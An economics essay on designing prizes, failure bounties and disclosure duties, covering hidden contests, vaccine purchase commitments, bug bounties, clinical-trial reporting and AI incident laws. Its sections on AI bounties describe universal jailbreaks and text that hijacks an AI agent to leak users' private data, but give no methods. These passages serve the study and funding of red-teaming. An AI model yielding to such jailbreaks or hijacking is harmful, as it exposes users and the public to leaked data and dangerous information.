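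In the hidden contest with equal shares, each contestant works until a time *T* that solves

λ*w* × [(1 − e^(−*N*λ*T*)) / (*N*(1 − e^(−λ*T*)))] × *p*(*T*) = *c*.

The term in square brackets is the share of the prize she expects if she succeeds, and *p*(*T*) is her belief when she knows only about her own failures. The hidden contest makes a success more likely if the left-hand side is still above *c* when work in the public contest would stop. For two contestants, this condition reduces to λ*w*/2 > *c*, so a contestant who knew her rival had succeeded would still work for half the prize. For more than two, λ*w*/2 > *c* is necessary but not sufficient. A sufficient condition is λ*w*/*N* ≥ *c*, which means she would work even if all her rivals had succeeded.

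### A case with two contestants

Halac and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has two contestants and two periods. The innovation is feasible with probability 1/2, and if it is, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2. The prize is 1 and a trial costs 0.1. Contestants who succeed in the same period split the prize. The table shows what a contestant can expect to earn from a second trial after her first has failed.

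| | Successes announced | Successes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.075 if the rival also failed, 0 if the rival succeeded | 0.0625 |
| Equal shares | 0.075 if the rival also failed, 0.25 if the rival succeeded | 0.104 |

When both contestants have failed, only the hidden contest with equal shares makes a second trial worth its cost. In that contest, each contestant thinks there is a 5/6 chance that her rival also failed, which would make the trial worth 0.075, and a 1/6 chance that her rival succeeded, which would make it worth 0.25. Her expected value from a second trial is therefore 0.104.

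The second trials raise the chance of at least one success from 37.5% to 46.9%. They also raise the average number of trials from 2 to 3.5, of which an average of 0.25 is wasted because the rival has already succeeded. If a trial cost 1/15 instead of 0.1, contestants would run the second trial in the public winner-takes-all contest, but they would not run it if the contest hid successes without sharing the prize.

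A hidden contest with equal shares may appeal to a funder on a tight budget. Suppose the four firms in the example offer a prize to four outside contractors, whose trials cost them 1 per unit of time. With a public winner-takes-all prize of 6, the full value of a success to the firms, the contractors would find a good option 80% of the time. If the firms can afford only 4, they would find one 67% of the time in a public contest and 78% of the time in a hidden contest with equal shares.

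However, the hidden contest uses an average of 1.40 units of trial time, compared with 0.88 for the public one. If a success is worth 6, the extra chance of finding one is worth 0.35, while the extra work costs 0.52. A funder who cares about the contractors' costs should therefore choose the public contest here. The hidden contest becomes better when a success is worth more than about 9. This fits the conclusion of Halac and colleagues that a hidden contest suits a planner whose budget is small relative to the value of the innovation. By contrast, the funder in Moroni's model has no budget limit and does best with full disclosure.

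If the prize is large enough to share among some of the contestants but not all, a compromise works better. Halac and colleagues consider contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. In the best of these, the organizer announces when *n* contestants have succeeded and splits the prize equally among those who succeed, where *n* is the largest number for which λ*w*/*n* ≥ *c*. The organizer may also need to limit entry. In one of their examples, a hidden contest is most likely to succeed with three contestants, and with more than 13 it does worse than a public one.

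Hiding successes also means that nobody can use the innovation until the deadline, a drawback the model leaves out by ignoring discounting. The delay matters a great deal if other firms are meant to learn from the result, so a hidden contest suits short programmes better than long ones. Contestants must also keep their successes secret, which they will want to do if λ*w*/*N* ≥ *c*, since news of a success would make their rivals work harder.

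Government purchasing already has some of these features. In 2007 the US Marine Corps invited companies to submit a new mine-resistant vehicle. According to Halac and colleagues, five companies' vehicles failed the initial tests, and the other two companies both received orders.

### How people behaved in these contests

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the two-period model on 56 participants in Alaska. Drawing a green chip from a bag counted as a success and was worth a $40 prize. There was a 20% chance that the bag held no green chips. Each draw cost $6, because participants received that much for not drawing. Everyone made choices for all four combinations of sharing and disclosure, with several proportions of green chips for the bag that held them. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and paid for it.

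The next table compares the two contests that theory favours. The earnings follow from the model, and the last column shows how much more often participants in the hidden contest tried again than those in the public contest who knew that both players had failed.

| Chance of success per draw from a good bag | Expected earnings from a second draw, public winner-takes-all | Expected earnings from a second draw, hidden equal shares | Observed difference in second draws |
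|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.06 | $5.86 | 4 points |
| 50% | $7.50 | $8.33 | 7 points |
| 75% | $3.75 | $7.97 | 60 points |

At 75%, the hidden contest worked as predicted, and this was the only case where the difference was statistically clear. At 25%, the theory predicted that the public contest would do better, but it didn't. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted earnings lie within 15 cents of the $6 cost on either side. The experiment shows that hiding successes and sharing the prize can help a great deal, but it hardly tests whether a public contest is better when the theory predicts it will be.

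Participants departed more clearly from the theory when successes were hidden and the winner took all. The theory predicted no second draws after a failure, but participants often made them. When the chance of success was 75%, they did so 43 percentage points more often than in the public winner-takes-all contest, where the theory also predicted none. Knowing that both players had failed discouraged them more than the fear that the prize had already gone. Sharing the prize still helped when successes were hidden, raising second draws by 14 percentage points at a 50% chance of success and by 16 at 75%.

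Participants also drew too readily at first. When a green chip was so unlikely that they should have kept their money, 66% still took part. Deck and Kimbrough point out that such mistakes can benefit the funder. A firm investing its own capital over several years may be less likely to make them.

### Promising to buy the result

An advance purchase commitment is a prize that depends on sales. Sponsors promise to add to the price of a future product if it meets a specification, and the seller agrees to limit what it charges. Kremer and colleagues explain that this addresses two problems. Poor countries can't pay enough to reward research on the diseases that affect them, and once a vaccine exists, buyers press for a price that doesn't cover the investment. The promise has to be binding because, after the research is done, a funder is also tempted to pay less than the investment requires.

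The main test was a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The programme began in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. It capped the price at $3.50 a dose under ten-year contracts and paid a subsidy on the initial doses. A company that committed to supplying 30 million doses a year, 15% of the expected need of 200 million, secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Pfizer and GSK each made that commitment in 2010.

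Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children received the pneumococcal vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, so they compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. In Gavi's countries, coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized against pneumococcus. The three economists had helped design the programme, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, notes that the estimates still need robustness checks.

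Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found much higher coverage than for comparable vaccines, but partly attributed this to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) disputes how much the fund achieved. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) reports that Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. With the subsidy, they earned $7.00 a dose on the first 21% of doses under each contract. Supply still fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

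MSF also argues that the commitment didn't speed up research, because one vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and other companies were already developing theirs. Writing in Development Today, MSF's Manica Balasegaram rejected the claim that the commitment had led GSK and Pfizer to develop vaccines suited to poor countries. A later evaluation for Gavi, based partly on 71 interviews, found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on products already in development.

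The critics seem right about research, and the programme's supporters have a reasonable case on supply. Kremer and colleagues themselves describe the vaccine as a close target, with suitable versions already in late trials, so the main task was to get factories built. The programme is therefore useful evidence about production but little evidence on whether a purchase commitment would get companies to run trials of something unproven. Hsu and Schwartz (2003) examined that question in *A Model of R&D Valuation and the Design of Research Incentives*, but only in a model. They found that purchase commitments were generally more effective than cost subsidies for vaccines, and that combining a commitment with a sponsor's contribution to costs worked best.

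### Setting the prize and the target

A prize that is too small can fail to prompt any trials. In the four-firm example, firms that start with a belief of 0.15 run none for a prize of 3. The funder pays nothing but learns nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the target was impossible. For this reason, Kremer and colleagues defend paying more than the expected cost of production. They calculate that $3.50 a dose was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal, although the figure depends on how else the sponsors would have used the savings. They concede that both companies continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. MSF's proposal to require cost information would reduce this uncertainty, but companies might also need to be paid for capacity and for the risk of price cuts elsewhere.

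Contestants may meet the target without producing anything useful. Requiring users to pay part of the price helps, because they won't buy a product that meets the specification but not their needs. The funder can also keep its test secret, as Netflix did when it offered $1 million for better film recommendations and judged entries on data that contestants couldn't see. Companies may lobby to have the specification written around their own product, so the people who write it should not depend on those companies for advice.

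Duplication is another risk. In Deck and Kimbrough's experiment, participants who shared the prize often copied a rival's success after learning of it. When the chance of success was 75%, they tried again 59 percentage points more often after a rival's success than after a joint failure. A funder who announces successes should therefore give the whole prize to the first to succeed. The funder may still want several suppliers, as Gavi did to encourage competition, but reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first.

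Prizes also give contestants no reason to report what didn't work. Suppose the four firms' contest ends without a winner at a belief of 1/6, and a new group that doesn't know about the failures starts again at 1/2. If that group runs another 1.61 units of trials, it has only a 13% chance of success, and the expected cost of 1.47 exceeds the expected benefit to everyone of 0.8. The funder can require entrants to submit records of failed trials, but releasing them during the contest would discourage the remaining contestants, so it should keep the records confidential until the deadline and then publish them. Where effort is hidden, the funder will also need some way to check the records, since a contestant with no prize to collect has little reason to keep them carefully.

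## Bounties for discovered failures

A failure bounty is a payment to whoever demonstrates a flaw in a technology that several firms use. All of them would benefit from knowing about the flaw, but the firm that finds it may have to admit that its own product is unsafe, and a prize for success gives nobody a reason to show that a technology fails.

### How large the bounty has to be

Suppose four firms use the same technology, and a test that costs 1 has a 10% chance of finding a flaw they all share. Knowing about the flaw saves each firm 6, because it can make repairs before damage occurs. A firm expects to save only 0.6 by running the test, so no firm runs it, even though the four together would expect to save 2.4.

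A bounty of 4 makes the test just worthwhile, since a 10% chance of 6 + 4 covers the cost of 1. But suppose that reporting the flaw costs the finder 5 in lost sales and bad publicity. A firm that found the flaw would turn down the 4, repair its own product and tell nobody. A bounty above 5 would get it to report flaws it already knows about, but it wouldn't look for them until the bounty reached 9.

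A find saves the other three firms a total of 18, which is its full external value. With a bounty of 18 and no reporting cost, a firm takes all 24 of the savings into account and runs every test with more than a 1 in 24 chance of a find, as a planner would. If reporting costs the finder 5 because customers move to the other three firms, the group loses nothing, and the funder can raise the bounty to 23. If the group loses the 5 as well, the right bounty is still 18.

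An independent tester has no sales to lose but also no product to repair, so she needs 10 to run the same test. A single firm saves only 6 from a find, so it won't pay 10 on its own. If the four firms paid 2.5 each, all of them would gain, but each would rather let the other three pay. Most companies with bounty programmes pay only for flaws in their own products, so they have no reason to fund tests that are worthwhile only because other firms would learn from them.

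### What higher bounties bought Google

The best evidence on bounties comes from software security. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for its least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. It covers 957 flaws found by 487 people.

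The total number of flaws rose by 37%, though it is unclear whether the rewards caused this. The evidence that they did is stronger for the most valuable finds. Google received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive systems, while two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant increase. The table covers two other, overlapping groups of valuable finds. Its last row is the increase in monthly spending divided by the increase in monthly finds.

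| | Flaws of high or critical severity | Reports of exceptional quality |
|---|---|---|
| Finds per month before the change | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Finds per month after the change | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Average payment before | $2,292 | $5,064 |
| Average payment after | $7,558 | $13,017 |
| Extra spending per additional find | $17,100 | $16,800 |

If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional report of a serious flaw cost Google more than twice the average payment, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. Subsidies and prizes have the same problem.

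The number of newcomers barely changed. Existing participants turned to more valuable targets, and a small group of unusually productive people joined. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to come across and respond little to pay, while a few professionals respond strongly. Some of the professionals may have left other companies' programmes, in which case Google gained some reports that those companies would otherwise have received.

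*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) compared programmes and found that one with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. This may partly reflect researchers choosing programmes with more flaws to find. The expected reward for searching further in the same programme falls with each find, and by the tenth it is about a third of what it was for the first, so researchers move on. A funder therefore needs a steady supply of new testers, and Google's experience suggests that higher pay alone won't bring many.

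Checking reports can cost as much as the rewards. Most reports to Google don't lead to a confirmed flaw, and Wang and colleagues describe a flood of worthless AI-written reports across the industry in 2025. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of unreliable reports, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. If checking a report costs 0.5 and one report in 20 is real, a funder spends 10 on checking for each real flaw, as much as the independent tester's bounty in the example.

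### What AI developers pay for

AI developers offer bounties for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce content its developer has blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's filters and reveals detailed harmful information about biological threats. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000 and turned a temporary programme into an ongoing one. Both programmes require testers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

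In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers other dangers, such as text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak the user's private information. Jailbreaks don't qualify. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. Its top reward for them was already $100,000, and in November it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). We would expect this gap from the example if a developer bases rewards on what a flaw would cost the developer itself, although security flaws may also be harder to find.

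Safety bounties can be small for the work involved. In an earlier Anthropic programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for up to $15,000, according to figures quoted in MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. One full reward, spread over all those hours, would have come to at most $5 an hour.

Bounties also favour flaws that a developer can isolate and repair. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that OpenAI originally excluded model safety from its bounty because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Under its new safety programme, OpenAI still asks for specific steps to fix any flaw outside the listed categories. Reporting a broad weakness in a model's behaviour that nobody knows how to repair will probably earn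 nothing, even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

### Rules for claims and payments

The first danger is that someone creates a flaw to claim the bounty. Even if staff are barred from claiming, an engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend report it, so a funder should hold back large payments until the developer has traced how the flaw got there. In a one-off campaign, the funder can limit the bounty to flaws that were present before it was announced.

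Reports of trivial flaws are a more common problem. Severity tiers help if the top tier pays much more than the bottom one. This worked at Google, where reports shifted towards the most sensitive systems. A funder should also pay only once for each underlying cause, or testers will split one flaw into several reports.

Strict standards of proof reduce the work of checking reports but can exclude important failures. OpenAI requires a hijacking to work at least half the time. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses would not qualify, yet a product with a million uses a day would produce it 1,000 times daily. For rare failures, a funder could instead ask for enough repeated tests to estimate the failure rate.

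When several people find the same flaw, the funder should normally pay only the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and the test always reveals it if it does. If ten outsiders run the test, a bounty of ten times the cost of one test will on average cover only a tenth of their total costs, so most will stay away. This is useful, because nine of the ten tests would teach nothing new. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had a similar rule, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion for partial results. But testers who can't see earlier reports may also avoid looking for flaws that nobody has found. To reduce this problem, the funder can announce that someone has claimed a reward for a particular part of the system without revealing how.

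If a common fund pays the whole bounty, developers can cut their own testing and rely on testers paid by the fund to find their mistakes. In the example, the developer of the flawed product should pay the 6 it saves, and the fund should add the 4 the independent tester still needs. Since a developer who pays part of the bounty has a reason to dispute the claim, somebody else should judge it. Anthropic currently judges claims at its "sole criteria and discretion".

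### Protecting testers from the companies they test

Besides spending time, a tester may risk a legal dispute or a lost account. If each test carries a 2% chance of such a loss, and the loss would cost her 50, the expected cost of a test doubles from 1 to 2, and she needs a bounty of 20 instead of 10. A credible promise not to punish her therefore saves the funder 10 per find.

Researchers who test AI models for safety flaws risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited many of the tests that reveal such flaws. Some companies promised not to sue security researchers, but Meta and Anthropic kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

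Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize these researchers' accounts. To keep out people who only pretend to do research, universities or other trusted bodies could approve testers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. These promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some research on model safety.

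Progress since then has been partial. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) urged policymakers to act, repeating that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing that its clients can adopt. But a company's promise binds only that company. GitHub warns participants in its bounty programme that it can't protect them from third parties, which matters when a test of one AI product also involves another company's service.

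### Getting the finding to other developers

In the example, the test saves 2.4 only if all four firms learn of the flaw. If the finding stays with one firm, the test saves 0.6 and isn't worth its cost, whoever pays. A public funder should therefore contribute to a company's bounty only if the company passes on what it learns.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A researcher who wants to tell every affected developer about a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

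Longpre and colleagues' remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that turns one submission into a standard report and sends it to the developers, security agencies and databases the finder selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement in which companies subscribe to reports about particular models or kinds of harm. Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with advice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI also relies on voluntary reports, unlike the incident-reporting laws in the next section.

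Confidentiality terms can prevent even a willing finder from using such a system. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may share or publish the finding itself but doesn't promise to. In the example, a firm that would lose 5 from bad publicity has a reason to pay the tester for silence as well as for finding the flaw. If the tester would otherwise have published the flaw, the other three firms lose 18 because of the bounty.

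These programmes have good reason for some secrecy, since they deal with information about biological weapons, but that doesn't justify keeping a flaw from other developers who could repair it. A better agreement would let the finder notify affected developers immediately and set a date after which she can publish. The model rules by Longpre and colleagues allow an agreed delay, usually 90 days.

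### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publication can do more harm than good if attackers can use a flaw before developers repair it. If early publication does 8 in damage to each of the four firms, the damage exceeds the 6 that each saves by knowing about the flaw. Private notice avoids this loss, and for most software flaws a fixed delay gives developers time to repair them. A universal jailbreak may have no quick repair, so the funder needs a way to extend the delay. The developer should not make this decision alone, because a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment will always ask for more time.

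Private sharing also has risks. A central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI not to keep one. But every recipient of a report could still leak it. If each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 22%. A coordinator can reduce this risk by first sending developers a harmless version of the test, then giving the full method only to those whose systems fail it.

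## Requiring experimenters to publish their results

A regulator can require everyone who runs trials to disclose them, whereas a bounty buys findings only from people who choose to come forward. The regulator can require firms to register each trial before it starts and state what it will measure. It can also require them to publish the results, good or bad. Finally, it can require them to report quickly when a trial or product has injured people or come close to it. Registration shows who is experimenting and which results are missing, but other firms learn from a trial only when its results come out.

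### Dead ends and head starts

Suppose a trial costs 1 and has a 1/4 chance of showing that a new method works, and the result is the same for every firm. If the method doesn't work and failures stay private, four firms can each spend 1 to find that out. Publishing the first failure saves the other three trials. Since the chance of failure is 3/4, the expected saving is 2.25.

Suppose a success is worth 6 to a firm that can use it privately for a while, but only 3 if rivals can copy it at once. With the head start, the expected return on the trial is 1.5. If the firm has to publish, the expected return falls to 0.75, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. The firm then doesn't run the trial, so others can't learn from its success or its failure.

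A payment of just over 0.25 per trial would make experimenting worthwhile again, much less than the 2.25 that publication can save. A publication duty therefore works better with a subsidy than alone, although each firm would still prefer another to go first. Exclusive rights, covered in a later section, are another way to protect the head start of the firm that ran the trial.

### Why secrecy can produce more trials

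Publication can reduce the number of trials even when firms lose nothing by being copied. In the model by Renault and colleagues, two firms take turns choosing between the safe and the risky option. Each sees what the other chooses but not the result. Firms that had to register their trials but not report the results would be in roughly this position.

Suppose a trial costs 1. A trial of a good option succeeds half the time and pays 4 when it does, and a trial of a bad option always fails. The safe option pays nothing, and a payoff one full round later is worth half as much. A lone firm then stops experimenting when the probability that the option is good falls to 0.40, while a planner continues until it falls to 0.31.

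If the firms start with a belief of 1/2 and the first trial fails, the belief falls to 1/3. When results are public, both firms then stop experimenting, although the planner would order one more trial. When results are private, the second firm doesn't know about the failure, so it still holds a belief of 1/2 and runs its own trial.

| | Public results | Private results | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
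| Starting belief 0.50: trials if none succeeds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Starting belief 0.50: joint payoff | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Starting belief 0.46: trials if none succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Starting belief 0.46: joint payoff | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The payoffs are expected present values for the two firms together. At a starting belief of 0.50, secrecy produces the efficient number of trials, but the firms earn less than they would with public results. If only the second firm succeeds, the first has already returned to the safe option and loses a turn before it notices that the second is still using the risky option. This delay costs more than the extra trial brings in. At 0.46, the extra trial isn't worth running even without the delay.

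As the first section noted, private results lead to at least as many trials as public ones, because a firm that sees the other persist has to allow for a success. A firm can also exploit this by bluffing. After a failure, it can run one more trial to make the other firm think it has succeeded and run another trial too. The bluffer pays for one trial and eventually learns the results of two. This is just worthwhile at a belief of

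*p̂* = *c*(1 − δ) / [*c*(1 − δ) + *g*(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))],

where *c* is the cost of a trial, λ the chance that it succeeds on a good option, *g* the average net income from an option known to be good, and δ the value today of 1 received a round later. In the example, *p̂* is 0.38, a little below the lone firm's 0.40.

Renault and colleagues also prove a lower bound for equilibria without randomization in which other firms assume that a firm returning to the safe option has had no success. If the risky option is bad, the firms in these equilibria run at least the efficient number of trials minus two. The upper limit is twice the efficient number because each firm's own failures are enough to make it stop by the time it has run the efficient number itself. With four firms, the limit would be four times the efficient number.

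This gives a regulator a case for secrecy only under some conditions. When firms are very patient, equilibria of this kind don't exist for some starting beliefs unless a good option succeeds almost every time. When they don't exist, the firms have to randomize, and the lower bound no longer holds. In one such randomized equilibrium, the firms run one, two or three trials where a planner would order two. The model also leaves out customers waiting for the product, who lose from slow learning too.

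### What changes if firms can talk

In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, the Heidhues, Rady and Strack paper introduced in the first section, firms also see each other's choices but not the results. Here, however, they can send each other messages at no cost. Since they aren't rivals, a firm that has succeeded loses nothing by saying so. A firm that has failed doesn't want to claim a success, because the other firm would then stay on the risky option whatever happened, and that firm's choices would no longer reveal anything. Honest messages can therefore produce any outcome that would be possible if results were public.

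The firms can do better still by agreeing to share their results later. In the 2012 version of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, both firms keep their results private for as long as a planner would want them to run trials, and then reveal them. Until then, each firm sees only its own failures, so its belief falls slowly. If the firms in the four-firm example start at a belief of 0.65 and complete the planner's trials without a success, a firm that knows only its own results still has a belief of 0.52. It therefore still expects slightly more income today from the risky option than from the safe one. If the failures had been public, everyone's belief would have fallen to 1/6. Keeping results private doesn't delay anyone from using a success, because all the firms are already on the risky option.

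This arrangement works only if firms start out optimistic enough and the chance of success in each period is not too high. If so, a regulator might do better to set a common publication date than to require firms to publish each result immediately. But the paper relies on firms having no reason to hide a success. Competing drug companies do have such a reason, so the experience with clinical trials is a useful test.

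### Clinical trials and the duty to report

American law gradually introduced duties to register clinical trials and report their results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) traces these duties to 1997, when Congress required registration of some trials for serious diseases. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start, and registrations immediately rose by 73%. A 2007 law required registration of most trials from phase 2 onwards, when companies first seriously test whether a drug works. It also required summary results, normally within a year of the trial's completion, and allowed fines of $10,000 a day.

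The 2007 law didn't require companies to report results for drugs that never won approval, which are often the failures that rivals most need to know about. A regulation known as the Final Rule extended the requirement to these drugs for trials completed from January 2017. It also required full protocols and statistical plans, and made more of the fields for reporting harm to patients compulsory.

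Early compliance was poor. Kao (2022) cites a 2011 analysis of 5,600 trials that found only 22% had reported results two years after completion. Cunningham and colleagues compare reporting of company-run phase 2 trials before and after the Final Rule.

| Share of phase 2 trials reported within two years | Completed 2010–2016 | Completed 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All company trials | 68% | 78% |
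| Successful company trials | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful company trials | 60% | 75% |
| Trials not run by companies | about 20% | about 60% |

Fines can't explain the improvement directly, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not imposed any. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency has sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013, followed by only eight formal notices of noncompliance, though it is now becoming stricter. Companies may still have feared fines, since many reported at the one-year deadline. The wider scope and clearer requirements probably also helped.

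A reported result can still mislead. Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes research in which companies facing more competition reported sooner but also changed their trials' stated objectives more extensively. If a company can change its objective after seeing the data, it can present a failure as a success at something else. Registration helps because readers can compare the original objective with the reported one.

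The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation imposes similar duties. Whatever the outcome of a trial, sponsors must submit a summary of the results and a version for lay readers to a public database within a year of the trial's end. National governments set the penalties.

### Whether rivals changed their research

Companies learn from one another's failures. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed drug projects from 1997 to 2014. When a rival project using the same technology for the same disease failed, companies more than doubled the rate at which they abandoned their own phase 2 projects. If the failed project used the same technology for a different disease, the rate rose by 18%. A failure in the same disease with a different technology made no difference on average.

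Krieger calculates that companies would have run 3.7% more phase 2 work if they had not learned about others' failures, and he estimates that they redirected more than $2 billion in spending. This is the best available measure of the value of news about failures, although some of the abandoned projects might have succeeded.

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, examined the 2007 law itself by comparing diseases studied mostly by companies with diseases where universities ran many of the trials. University researchers had already disclosed much of their work to satisfy the journals, so the law should have brought out more new information about the first group of diseases. After the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. These changes were larger in the first group, and companies short of money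 reacted most. Drugs for the first group of diseases also caused serious harm to patients less often.

Hsu and colleagues find that companies dropped more projects, and conclude that they were learning from the details of rivals' failed trials. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the law, which exempted trials of many failed drugs from reporting results until 2017. The finding may be sound even if the explanation is incomplete.

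Their estimates of the effect on health are mixed. People with diseases where research grew more slowly after the law would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of healthy life if those diseases had received as much investment as the others. But the loss of health was 8.76% smaller for diseases where drugs became safer. These estimates compare groups of diseases that differ in many other ways, so they don't establish whether the law did more good than harm.

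Cunningham and colleagues find that publication also slowed companies down. After the Final Rule, the median phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from 700. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

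Two findings suggest that companies were waiting for rivals' results, though costs or technology could also have changed at the same time. Trials not run by companies slowed much less, even though their reporting improved more, so the paperwork alone probably didn't cause the slowdown. In cancer research, company trials had fewer active sites when more trials of related drugs had finished but not yet reported results, and this pattern was stronger after the rule.

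Some of this waiting may come from competition. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a company may hold back until it knows whether a rival has captured the market, even if the rival's result reveals nothing about the company's own drug. In their data, successes with the same biological mechanism encouraged companies to start trials, while successes in the same class of treatment discouraged them. In their model, less than full disclosure can also be best when patients gain a great deal from an early success. Whether that applies to the Final Rule depends on how the harm from 200 days of delay compares with the benefit of avoiding dead ends, which neither study measures directly.

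### What AI developers have to report

AI legislation has focused on harm and serious risk. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Officials must not disclose confidential information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their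 models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

Rivals will see little of what developers report to California. The state exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office that receives them will publish only an annual summary without developers' names. Developers must publish some information about risk when they release a new model, but they can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

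Under these laws, officials can learn about a danger while developers still repeat each other's failed experiments. If a developer spends six months on a safety method that doesn't work, and nobody gets hurt, it generally has no incident to report. Another developer can then spend six months on the same method. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require developers to report their results too. As in drug development, that could shrink the head start a developer gains from its own experiments and tempt developers to wait for others' results.

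### Choosing the delay, the recipient, the detail and the protection

Delaying publication can preserve enough of a firm's head start to keep trials worthwhile. In the opening example, a success is worth 3 plus the part of the head start the firm keeps. The trial breaks even when the delay protects a third of the head start, because a success is then worth 4. Any longer delay leaves rivals exploring dead ends needlessly, unless it is needed to make trials with poorer prospects worthwhile.

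A regulator may want experimenters to publish failures early and successes later, since a failure yields no new product to protect. But if experimenters must report every failure within a month, rivals can infer a success when the month passes without a report. This may be acceptable when the valuable secret is how the method works, but all results need the same delay when knowing that it worked would be enough to set off a race.

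Staggered publication dates give firms a reason to wait for the next result. A common date removes that reason if all the firms run their trials at the same time, as in the model where they talk only at the end. If they start at different times, the regulator can't fully remove the incentive to wait, but it can shorten the wait by enforcing the deadline.

Reports should go to whoever needs to act on them. An authority that can halt a dangerous trial needs to hear of harm within hours or days, before anyone has established the cause. Other firms need the results of failed trials, and if the regulator keeps these confidential, firms will keep repeating the same trials. If details could help an attacker, the regulator can tell the affected firms which approach failed without explaining how to reproduce it.

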